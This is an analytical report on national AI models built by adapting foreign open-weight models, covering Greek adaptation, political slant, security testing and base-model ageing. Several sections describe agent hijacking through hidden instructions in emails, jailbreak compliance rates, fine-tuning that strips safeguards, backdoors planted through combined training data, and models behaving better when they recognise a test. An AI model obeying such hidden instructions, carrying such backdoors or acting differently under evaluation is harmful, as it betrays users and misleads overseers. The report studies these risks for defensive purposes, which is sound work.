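Countries do not need to adapt a foreign model before training their own, and adaptation has often come last. Sarvam and some of the Swiss researchers adapted first and trained from scratch later, as we would expect if adaptation taught countries to train their own models. Singapore did the reverse, and so did Sweden, whose GPT-SW3 family began with models trained from scratch and later added others based on Llama 3. The Emirates had trained models of their own before K2 Think. According to Chavez, the Netherlands and Japan started national models from scratch without adapting a foreign one first.

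Money and chips explain the timing better. Sarvam trained its large models after the government gave it thousands of chips, and the Swiss trained Apertus soon after the Alps supercomputer opened. Chile, which had neither, adapted Llama. CNAS finds that the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment in sovereign AI, with the Emirates and Japan making up nearly two-thirds.

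Besides money, a team needs to know how to use the chips. Several of these teams first practised on small models of their own. Sarvam trained a model with 2 billion weights before it trained one with 105 billion, and MBZUAI worked its way up over two years. Japan's engineers similarly refitted an old fighter before they redesigned the F-16. Teams that adapt models learn skills they need anyway, such as cleaning text, testing and fine-tuning, but they seem to learn pretraining mainly by doing it.

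Singapore's choice makes it harder to score countries by whether they train models from scratch. Its team showed it could pretrain a small model, then decided the result was not worth the cost. Singapore still controls how its models are used, can change them, and renews them by switching suppliers. It is harder to know how much of its pretraining skill remains after three years without practice.

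A fair test would give the same chips to teams that had adapted existing models and teams that had trained their own. South Korea's contest came close, but SK Telecom bought its own chips while the ministry arranged LG's, and the companies differ in many other ways. SK Telecom had adapted Qwen for one of its earlier models, while LG had trained its EXAONE models from scratch for years. LG scored highest in the first round, which shows at most that a history of adaptation gave SK Telecom no obvious advantage.

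## Laboratory measurements: what adaptation changes and what it leaves in place

Meta and Google did nearly all of the training behind Chile's Latam-GPT and Slovenia's GaMS. Researchers can measure how much a national team changed by testing a model before and after adaptation. Their measurements show that a modest amount of extra training greatly improves a model's performance in a small language and can remove most of its political slant. They also show that adaptation can cause unintended damage, and that nobody can prove a downloaded model free of hidden behaviour.

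### How Llama became a Greek model

*Krikri* (Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2025), from a research centre in Athens, is one of the fullest published accounts of an adaptation. It describes how the researchers turned the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 into a Greek model.

The team began with the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 splits text into tokens from a fixed list of 128,000 entries, and so few are Greek that it breaks Greek words almost into letters. It needs an average of 2.73 tokens for a Greek word and 1.33 for an English one, so a Greek document takes about twice as much computing as an English one of the same length. The team added 20,992 entries, which cut the Greek figure to 1.65 and left the English one unchanged. Each new entry needs an embedding, the set of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The team set each embedding to the average of those for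 the fragments it replaced, then trained only the new entries on 5 billion tokens and kept every other weight fixed. Training everything at once might have let errors from the unfamiliar entries disrupt what the model had already learned. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer instead of expanding it, which put Khmer, Lao and Tamil at a disadvantage.

The next step was continued pretraining, in which the team let all the weights change and trained the model on 110 billion tokens, using the same basic procedure as Meta but different text. The main danger at this stage is catastrophic forgetting, where the model can lose some of its English, mathematics or programming as its weights shift towards predicting Greek. The team therefore kept the Greek share to 60 percent and filled the rest with English, translations, mathematics and code. It started with a mixture close to Meta's, moved gradually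 towards Greek, and repeated short stretches of English and code along the way. The run took about 50 days on 16 NVIDIA H200 chips. A final pass over 3.5 billion tokens of the best material included questions and answers written by stronger models, and these raised the Greek scores by 2.1 points.

At this point the model could continue a text but was a poor assistant, so the team fine-tuned it on about 1.5 million examples of instructions and answers. Few such examples exist in Greek, so the researchers translated English ones, had Google's Gemma 2 write new answers, and used another model built on Gemma 2 to score them. They finished with direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and adjusts the weights to make the better answer in each pair more likely.

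Some teams add reinforcement learning, as MBZUAI did for K2 Think. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it knows, since it adds no new text to the training data.

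| Step | What it can alter | What it leaves mostly in place |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary extension | How the model splits text, and so the cost of running it in that language | The model's knowledge and behaviour |
| Continued pretraining | Fluency, and knowledge of the country and its institutions | Most knowledge from the first pretraining |
| Fine-tuning | Tone, format, refusals and opinions | Gaps in knowledge, and habits that the examples do not touch |
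| Reinforcement learning | Skill at tasks with answers that can be scored | Knowledge that pretraining never supplied |

None of these steps normally changes the architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and how they connect. Weights work only in the architecture the publisher trained them for, so a team that wants a substantially different design has to start again. The steps don't reveal the publisher's training data either, so Roussis and colleagues could only guess from Llama's incoherent Greek that Meta had used very little Greek text.

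### The national share of the training

Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. Two go into making the prediction, and four into working out how to correct the weights. In total:

calculations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

If a team continues to train a model without changing its size, the first two terms are the same for the team and the publisher, so the national share of the computing equals the team's share of the tokens. A team that adds 100 billion tokens to a base trained on 15 trillion contributes 100 ÷ 15,100, or about 0.7 percent, of the computing.

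The ratio is similar for Krikri. Meta has said that it trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the Greek team's three runs total about 119 billion, or about 0.8% of that.

| Training | Tokens | Calculations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's pretraining of the 8-billion-weight model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 99.2% |
| All the Greek team's pretraining | 119 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 0.8% |
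| The Greek-language text in its main run | 66 billion | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |

The new vocabulary made the model about 2 percent larger, which barely affects the result. More effort would not have changed the result much either, because reaching a share of 10 percent would have taken about 1.7 trillion tokens, some thirty times all the Greek text the team had collected.

But Greece gained more than the 0.8 percent share of computing suggests. That share measures only volume, so a Greek legal text counts the same as one more English web page, although it adds far more to a model that has seen hardly any Greek. The share also leaves out the months the team spent collecting and cleaning text. The local content of a licensed aircraft can similarly understate what its builders learned. Japan's engineers replaced only a fraction of the old F-4 and still got valuable practice at integration.

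Better work can even score lower on this measure. With Llama's original vocabulary, the same Greek text would have come to about 109 billion tokens instead of 66 billion. That would have raised the team's share to about 1 percent, but the model would have been slower and probably worse. The Swiss team did all of the training for Apertus, on about as many tokens as Meta used, and the model still performed well below the best ones.

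### Better Greek, weaker mathematics

The change in test scores is the best evidence that the small share mattered. The first three rows of this table compare the two models after pretraining, and the rest compare the fine-tuned assistants.

| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Krikri |
|---|---|---|
| Six Greek tests, average | 48.7 | 59.5 |
| Greek medical questions | 33.4 | 53.8 |
| Six English tests, average | 66.2 | 67.0 |
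| Following instructions in Greek | 45.8 | 67.5 |
| Hard requests in Greek, wins against GPT-4o mini | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| Difficult English knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 25.7 |
| English mathematics | 15.6 | 11.8 |

Krikri did slightly worse than Llama on four of the six English tests, but a large gain on one reading test pulled its average up. Roussis and colleagues are therefore too generous in presenting that average as proof that the model forgot nothing. The drops in mathematics and on the harder knowledge questions are also noticeable. This is still a good trade for a ministry that wants letters drafted in Greek. The Greek gains also call for some caution, because four of the six Greek tests are machine translations of English ones and are weak evidence of what the model knows about Greece.

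Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights and no Greek adaptation, did as well as Krikri on the hard Greek requests, winning 32.2 percent of the time, but it needs more than three times as much computing to run. So part of the Greek team's achievement was matching a bigger model's Greek with a small one, which matters a good deal to a hospital with one server. An adapted model can also fall behind a better base model. The same researchers' earlier Greek model, Meltemi, built on a Mistral model, averaged 47.9 on the Greek tests, slightly below the unadapted Llama 3.1.

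### Whether a political slant survives

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that developers can rename an adapted Chinese model and build it into other products without revealing its origin, and that these products keep the behaviour the model learned from its first developer. The origin is indeed easy to hide, but how much of the behaviour survives depends on how developers adapted the model, and several teams have now measured this.

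The original models are slanted, though unevenly. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found that they gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. But the testing company Vals AI found that one Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered with a plain yes when asked whether China violates human rights.

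*Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes the largest published attempt to remove the slant. Nous Research, a company that modifies open models, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on answers from Inkling, an American open model. It tested the result on 803 questions about subjects such as surveillance, democracy and free expression. For each question, the researchers took two to four facts from a dated source and noted the wording Chinese officials use on the subject. Another language model then graded the answers without being told which model had written them. It judged whether each answer stated the facts and whether it adopted the official account as its own, and it had to quote the offending phrase to record propaganda.

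The share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 percent to 0.9 percent, about the same as for American and French models. According to a Korean summary, *Arete-27B* (2026), Nous used only 52.8 million tokens of training and no reinforcement learning. If Alibaba pretrained Qwen on 15 trillion tokens, the number Meta used for Llama, Nous used less than four millionths as many tokens as Alibaba.

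Fine-tuning could not change the model's knowledge as easily. The score for stating the facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, while Inkling scored 3.96. Some of that rise must come from the scoring rule, which gave zero to any answer that denied a fact, so a model could score higher just by no longer denying facts. Fine-tuning can stop a model from giving the party's version of an event, but the model can still state few facts about the event if its training data barely covered it.

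All the questions and training examples were in English, which is a serious gap because a test in English can miss most of a model's slant. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic.

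*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net, 2026) describes two smaller measurements that partly fill the gap. Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and another model judged 98 of the answers censored. After Interpretic edited the weights directly, the number fell to 4. The company did not explain how it edited the weights or which model judged the answers, and the article's Chinese edition notes that no outsider had repeated the work by the start of November. Like Nous, Interpretic publishes the modified model and has an interest in reporting success.

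For a middle power, the language that matters is usually neither English nor Chinese. The same article cites SpeechMap, a public research project that tested the earlier Qwen3 models in 2025. The models censored most thoroughly in Chinese and also censored in English, but did so only some of the time in Finnish. A Finnish ministry might encounter less censorship than an English-speaking one, but would find it harder to predict.

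*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a Vals AI study, tested models in five languages and compared several modified versions of Qwen. Some leaned less towards Beijing than the original, but the original's lean "can still creep out". Chinese models were also more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, and generally less so when told that they were working for an American company. Recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused to answer and more often endorsed the official position, which a user may not notice. The study also found that some models from other countries, including OpenAI's newest image generator, used official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

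Nous, Interpretic and the developers of most of these versions set out to remove the slant. A national team that trains Qwen on Thai newspapers and then on Thai instructions has a different aim, and none of these experiments shows what happens to the slant in that case. Training on the newspapers would probably change how the model discusses Thailand more than how it discusses Taiwan.

### Where in the training a slant comes from

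Publishers often release a model both before and after fine-tuning. A national team can largely avoid a slant introduced in fine-tuning by starting from the earlier version, as the Greek team did with Llama, but it inherits a slant introduced in pretraining whichever version it uses.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training produces political bias. *We're Cooked!* (2026), a study of political bias in recipe translations, cites Bladon and Bent's finding that geopolitical bias originates to a significant extent in the later stages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that changing the language of the question shifted the answers more than any other method tried. The paper interprets this as a sign that the slant on some issues came from the pretraining text. That inference is reasonable but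 indirect, since fine-tuning examples also differ by language.

Both are probably right about different things. Developers probably add a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen protests late in training, whereas associations between groups of people and their supposed traits build up over trillions of tokens. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined stereotypes, such as those about gender, in three model families, including Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning changed how strongly the models expressed the stereotypes, but the stereotypes stayed in the same parts of the network.

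Some biases also resist removal more than others. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) calls a bias deep if it persists when the researcher rewords the question, and shallow if it disappears. When the researchers fine-tuned an open model on varied answers, shallow biases fell by 10.3 points and deep ones by 4.5. A national team that tests its model with only one wording per question would overestimate how much bias it had removed.

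DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model is the best-studied case. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent groups that fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it had refused. The modified versions refused less and could still reason. The article concludes that R1's censorship is neither a superficial layer that comes off easily nor a permanent part of the model.

The slant can also pass between models through training data, without any shared weights. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship passed to models trained on its outputs. Many national teams use a foreign model to write their training examples, so a team that builds on a Meta model could still pick up Beijing's views from a Chinese model's outputs.

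How much this matters depends on the task. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on financial questions and recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts (0.08 percent). The main trigger was the name of a Chinese political leader in a company's annual report. Refusals also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2.6 refused 20 times, six of them over Nintendo's report, which contains nothing political. A ministry that runs the weights on its own servers avoids filters in the provider's service. However, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that restrictions in the weights remain in every copy and adaptation, although its experiments on ten models could not separate the effects of the weights from those of the filters around them.

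### Flaws that US government testers found

A national model may inherit security weaknesses as well as politics from the foreign model it is built on. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. One test measured agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. In a simulated office, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or gave away users' passwords. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

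The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was open about the conclusion it wanted readers to draw. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The numbers may be sound, but American AI is also foreign to a government in Seoul or Ljubljana, so the warning applies equally to relying on it.

CAISI's later work is harder to dismiss as salesmanship, because some of it favours a Chinese company. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and that it withstood new attacks better than other open models, though not as well as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But when testers stated no malicious intent, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Similarly, *UK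 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its weights on the agency's own machines, but in the security tests it left on the filters that American companies place around their closed models. The results therefore reflect both how the developer trained each model and any safeguards around it. They are useful to a ministry choosing between a downloaded model and a paid service, since those options differ in the same ways. They are a poor guide to whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully than American ones.

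The company Hirundo found another flaw in code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. It asked the model to write the same small web service many times, changing only the client named in the instructions, then used a public test to run known attacks on the results. The attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo could not tell whether anyone had intended the difference. It tested only one model, and it picked the task with the clearest gap from a sample of 11, so the true effect is probably smaller. Retraining the model to remove the behaviour eliminated most of the gaps, but a significant difference remained in one comparison between an American contractor and a neutral client.

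Governments that plan to build on Chinese models cannot count on the United States to test those models in time. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that American testing had been "slow and sporadic". According to the official, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CAISI also tests only the version the publisher released. A ministry that has retrained a model needs its own tests, because retraining may have reduced or worsened the flaws.

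### When harmless training weakens safeguards

Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can happen by accident. When they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 assistant on ordinary collections of instructions and answers with almost no harmful content, the share of dangerous requests it answered harmfully rose from under 1 percent to between 16 and 19 percent. The likely reason is that the examples always show the assistant helping, which teaches it to always help.

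Llama 2 is an old model, and developers have since looked for ways to make safeguards last. But the weakness follows from how fine-tuning works, and the experiments on political slant rely on the same mechanism. If fine-tuning on 52.8 million tokens can remove most of a model's propaganda, fine-tuning on a similar amount can remove its safeguards. The House committees put the cost of doing this to Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

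A team that starts from the finished assistant may damage the publisher's safety training without noticing. A team that starts from the pretrained version has little safety training to damage and must supply its own. Roussis and colleagues, who started their Greek model from a pretrained version, added safety examples, including some they wrote about Greek sensitivities, and reviewed answers by hand. They state that they did not systematically evaluate the model for risks such as hate speech or misinformation, partly because there are hardly any Greek tests for these.

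Few national strategies mention this drawback of having control over change. A Greek hospital using Gemini can blame Google if the assistant gives dangerous advice. If the hospital uses an adapted model, only the people who adapted it are in a position to find the fault, and they may have three or four researchers and no Greek test to run.

### Behaviour planted through training data

An attacker who can slip text into a team's training data might also try to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, called a trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model acts normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

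Teams usually defend against this by screening their data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that mixing a little bad text into a lot of good text can increase the harm, although teams tend to assume that it dilutes it. Their main experiment used a harmless behaviour, answering in German, with a person's name as the trigger. None of the training examples contained a German word. A small Qwen model trained on the planted examples alone never answered in German. When the researchers added a large amount of clean data of the same type, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the name appeared, and never otherwise.

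Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that every planted example contains both an ordinary task and the trigger, so the training algorithm cannot separate the two and tends to link the odd behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger shift that link to the trigger. The effect also appeared with a small Gemma model and in a simple image classifier. In a more worrying version, the planted examples showed a model cheating on its assignments. Clean data raised the share of harmful or hostile answers from 7 percent to 16 percent, but only under an instruction like the one used in training.

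The researchers controlled the contents of each training set and used small models, and the harmful effect was modest. Even so, the result is directly relevant to national projects, which gather text from many sources. Slovenia accepts text uploaded by any citizen, and other teams take large collections from the internet. A team that tests each contribution separately could find them all harmless and still train a backdoor into its model by combining them.

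### What the holder of the weights can check

A team that has a model's weights can test it in ways that a customer of a closed service cannot. It can ask the model as many questions as it likes without the publisher knowing, run exactly the same version next year, and examine the model's internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a pretrained model to imitate the internal activity of its fine-tuned version on harmless text, then looks for subjects on which the two still differ. Chinese political topics stood out above all others in Qwen2.5 but did not stand out in Llama 2. A team can therefore use the method to find subjects that deserve closer testing, provided that the publisher has released both versions.

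Finding a trigger that nobody suspects is much harder. A team that can put 1,000 questions a second to its model could try every word in a 50,000-word dictionary in under a minute. Trying all 2.5 billion possible two-word phrases would take about a month, and trying all three-word phrases would take some 4,000 years. Better methods narrow the search, but none can guarantee that a model has no trigger.

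Ordinary tests can also mislead. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about which answer the tester expected. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does in actual use.

A team also cannot tell from the weights why a model behaves as it does. Hirundo could measure the difference in the model's code but could not tell whether an engineer, a regulator or an accident of the training text had caused it. To find the cause, a team would need the publisher's data and training records, which companies like Alibaba and Meta do not release. Apertus is one of the few models whose original training text a team could search, but Clarke and colleagues' result means the team would still have to test the data in combination as well as file by file.

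## Release records and benchmark data: what happens when the base model ages

A downloaded model keeps working if its publisher stops releasing new ones, but other models surpass it, and a government that wants to keep up has to repeat most of its adaptation on a newer base model. Benchmark scores show how quickly a base model falls behind, and release records show whether publishers keep releasing replacements.

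### How fast a frozen model falls behind

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

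Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, is a good example of an ageing base model because governments have built on Llama more than on any other model family.

| Date | Best score | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights (score 129) | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights (score 125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 130 | 1 behind | 5 behind |
| July 2025 | 148 | 19 behind | 22 behind |
| July 2026 | 162 | 34 behind | 37 behind |
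| November 2026 | 174 | 45 behind | 49 behind |

The last row uses the record that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set on release (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch changed its scoring method around that time, which moved most scores by about a point.

A national model can be out of date at release, as Chile's Latam-GPT was. Its base, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was 19 months old when the team released Latam-GPT in February 2026, and scored about 31 points below that month's best model on the benchmark index. The added training on Latin American text probably did little to close that gap, because the index mostly measures skills such as mathematics and programming.

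A government choosing an open model would compare its old base with a newer one that runs on the same machines, rather than with the best closed model. Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) scored 122 in June 2024. Gemma 3 scored 131 at the same size in March 2025, and Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) scored 142 in April 2026. In under two years, a team that stayed on Gemma 2 therefore missed a 20-point gain that would have needed hardly any extra hardware.

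The points are abstract, but Epoch offers a rough conversion. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, another research group. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, 14 points a year means

2^(14/5) ≈ 7

so the best model's tasks would become about seven times as long in a year, and nearly fifty times as long in two. The correspondence dates from the launch and may not have held since.

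### Which work suffers

A frozen model drafts letters, translates forms and sorts complaints as well as it did when it was new. Old and new models both score close to 100 percent on easy tests, so a higher index score makes no difference there. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an unnamed investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95 percent of business queries. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compares using the best AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Mozilla promotes open models, but Krikorian is probably right about a ministry's routine work.

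A frozen model also lacks information about laws passed after it was trained. A team can fix this without a new base model by attaching the relevant documents to each question or by training the model on recent text.

An ageing base model hurts performance much more on long tasks, especially multi-step programming and research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open and closed models could both do tasks that take people less than eight hours, but only the closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours. Open models could do these longer tasks about four months later. A government that wants AI to modernise its old software would notice at once if the base model were two years old.

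In cybersecurity, an ageing model leaves its users less secure in absolute terms, because attackers can download the newest open models. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 used published security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A ministry that searches its software for flaws with a 2024 model may face attackers who use a 2026 one.

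### How far behind open models are

Even a team that always moves to the newest open model stays some way behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which uses a different scale from Epoch's. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score.

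On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

In Raschka's figures, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that.

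The gap between open-weight models and the frontier has not clearly narrowed. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and, in a later analysis, at four months for the period from January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3 scored 160 and the best closed models scored 171, though some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

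Open models probably lag by more than three months on the kind of work a government would pay for. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Epoch also cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, the open ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding.

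### Adding up the delays

A national model starts with the lag of its base and adds the time the team needs to adapt it. It then falls further behind for as long as it stays in service:

lag = lag of the base at release + time to adapt + time in service

The table applies this to three invented teams, using Raschka's figures for the bases, rounded to three and six months.

| Team | Base | Time to adapt | Time in service | Lag at launch | Lag at replacement |
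|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Best Chinese model | 12 months | 24 months | 15 months | 39 months |
| Fast | Best Chinese model | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Fast | Best American model | 3 months | 12 months | 9 months | 21 months |

A government that avoids Chinese models for political reasons falls about three months behind. A government falls much further behind if it takes a year to adapt each base model and replaces the base every two years, whichever country the base comes from. Staff who can adapt new bases quickly therefore matter more than access to the best one.

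### What a team has to redo

A team cannot copy its adaptation from one base model to another, because the changed weights work only in the model they came from. The team can reuse its text collection, cleaning software, tests and experience, but it has to run the training again.

Japan's Swallow project, run by researchers at what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo and at a national research institute, has done this repeatedly. Other Japanese teams train models from scratch.

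| Swallow version | Base | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Llama 2 | Added about 11,000 vocabulary entries and continued the pretraining on about 100 billion tokens, mostly Japanese |
| Spring 2024 | Two Mistral models | Repeated the continued pretraining |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | Repeated it, but kept Meta's vocabulary, which by then handled Japanese better |
| From late 2024 | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Repeated it on a new and much larger collection of Japanese web text |
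| 2025 | Gemma 2 | Repeated it on a Google model |
| Early 2026 | GPT-OSS and Qwen3 | Repeated it and added reinforcement learning |

The Swallow team repeated the continued pretraining for every base model. As publishers improved their models, some steps, such as extending the vocabulary, became unnecessary, but fine-tuning took more work because newer models need a more elaborate process to keep their reasoning ability. Swallow has used models from Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, so none of these companies could have ended the project by closing its models.

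The computing needed to repeat the training once is affordable. The Greek team's main run took about 50 days on 16 chips, or 19,200 chip-hours, which would cost about $58,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Training a model with 70 billion weights on the same text takes nearly nine times as much computing, or about $500,000. That is close to the $550,000 that Chile spent on Latam-GPT, although Chile used different text.

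Other organisations downstream also have to repeat their work. When the University of Ljubljana moves GaMS to a newer Gemma, the company Better has to fine-tune the new version on medical texts, and the hospital has to test the application again. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 24 percent named maintenance and updates as a challenge of using open models, while 17 percent said the models did not perform well enough. A hospital may reasonably keep an old model that it has already checked.

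A team can sometimes improve a model without a new base. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026), meaning the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that the model beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a third as many weights. A country cut off from new bases could therefore keep improving an old one for a while. But it would need Z.ai's skill at reinforcement learning, and among national projects only the Emirati K2 Think team has published much work on it.

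### Who still publishes weights

Governments that chose Llama have already faced a gap in supply. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and no other notable open language model until Muse Glimmer in August 2026. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 18 points in those sixteen months.

Meta announced a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but kept it closed. After reviews of the model's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said it was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, Consensus Drift reported. In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

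Alibaba has held back some of its strongest models. Epoch's data list Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through an API. Consensus Drift interpreted such decisions as a sign of a more closed approach. Alibaba still publishes smaller models, including the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8 in August 2026, and most national projects use models of about that size.

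Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 as a paid service in August 2026 and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. According to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company delayed the weights to finish safety work and then released them.

| Publisher | Limits on releases | New open releases |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Kept Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Muse Glimmer, August 2026; Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
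| Alibaba | Some large Qwen models only through an API | Smaller Qwen models, including Qwen3.8 |
| Z.ai | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights | GLM-5.3, after the delay |
| Moonshot | Stricter licence from Kimi K3 | Kimi K3, July 2026; Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Flagship models closed | GPT-OSS, August 2025 |
| Thinking Machines (United States) | | Inkling, July 2026 |
| Amazon | | Ergo, December 2026 |

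Before Meta's return, Alderson argued in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that companies were publishing less and under tighter terms, and that most of the best open models might soon disappear. Since then, some licences have become stricter and companies often sell access before they publish weights, but more American companies now publish strong models than when Alderson wrote. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

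According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter passes queries from developers around the world to many model providers, so these figures do not show which models governments use.

### The chips needed to run a large model

The largest open models need a lot of memory, because a computer has to hold all the weights to run them at a useful speed. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, against 753 billion for GLM-5.2. The memory they take depends on how precisely the computer stores each weight:

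memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Kimi K3's weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Developers usually compress large models to about half a byte per weight, which slightly reduces accuracy. A DeepSeek model with 304 billion weights is a 167-gigabyte download (Willison, 2026), or 0.55 bytes per weight. At that rate, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.5 terabytes.

NVIDIA's H200, the chip the Greek and Singaporean teams used, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many H200s it takes just to hold each of several open models at 0.55 bytes per weight. The sizes of Ergo and Tencent's Hy4 come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten*.

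| Model | Weights | Memory | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,540 GB | 11 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 600 GB | 5 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 425 GB | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 15 GB | 1 |

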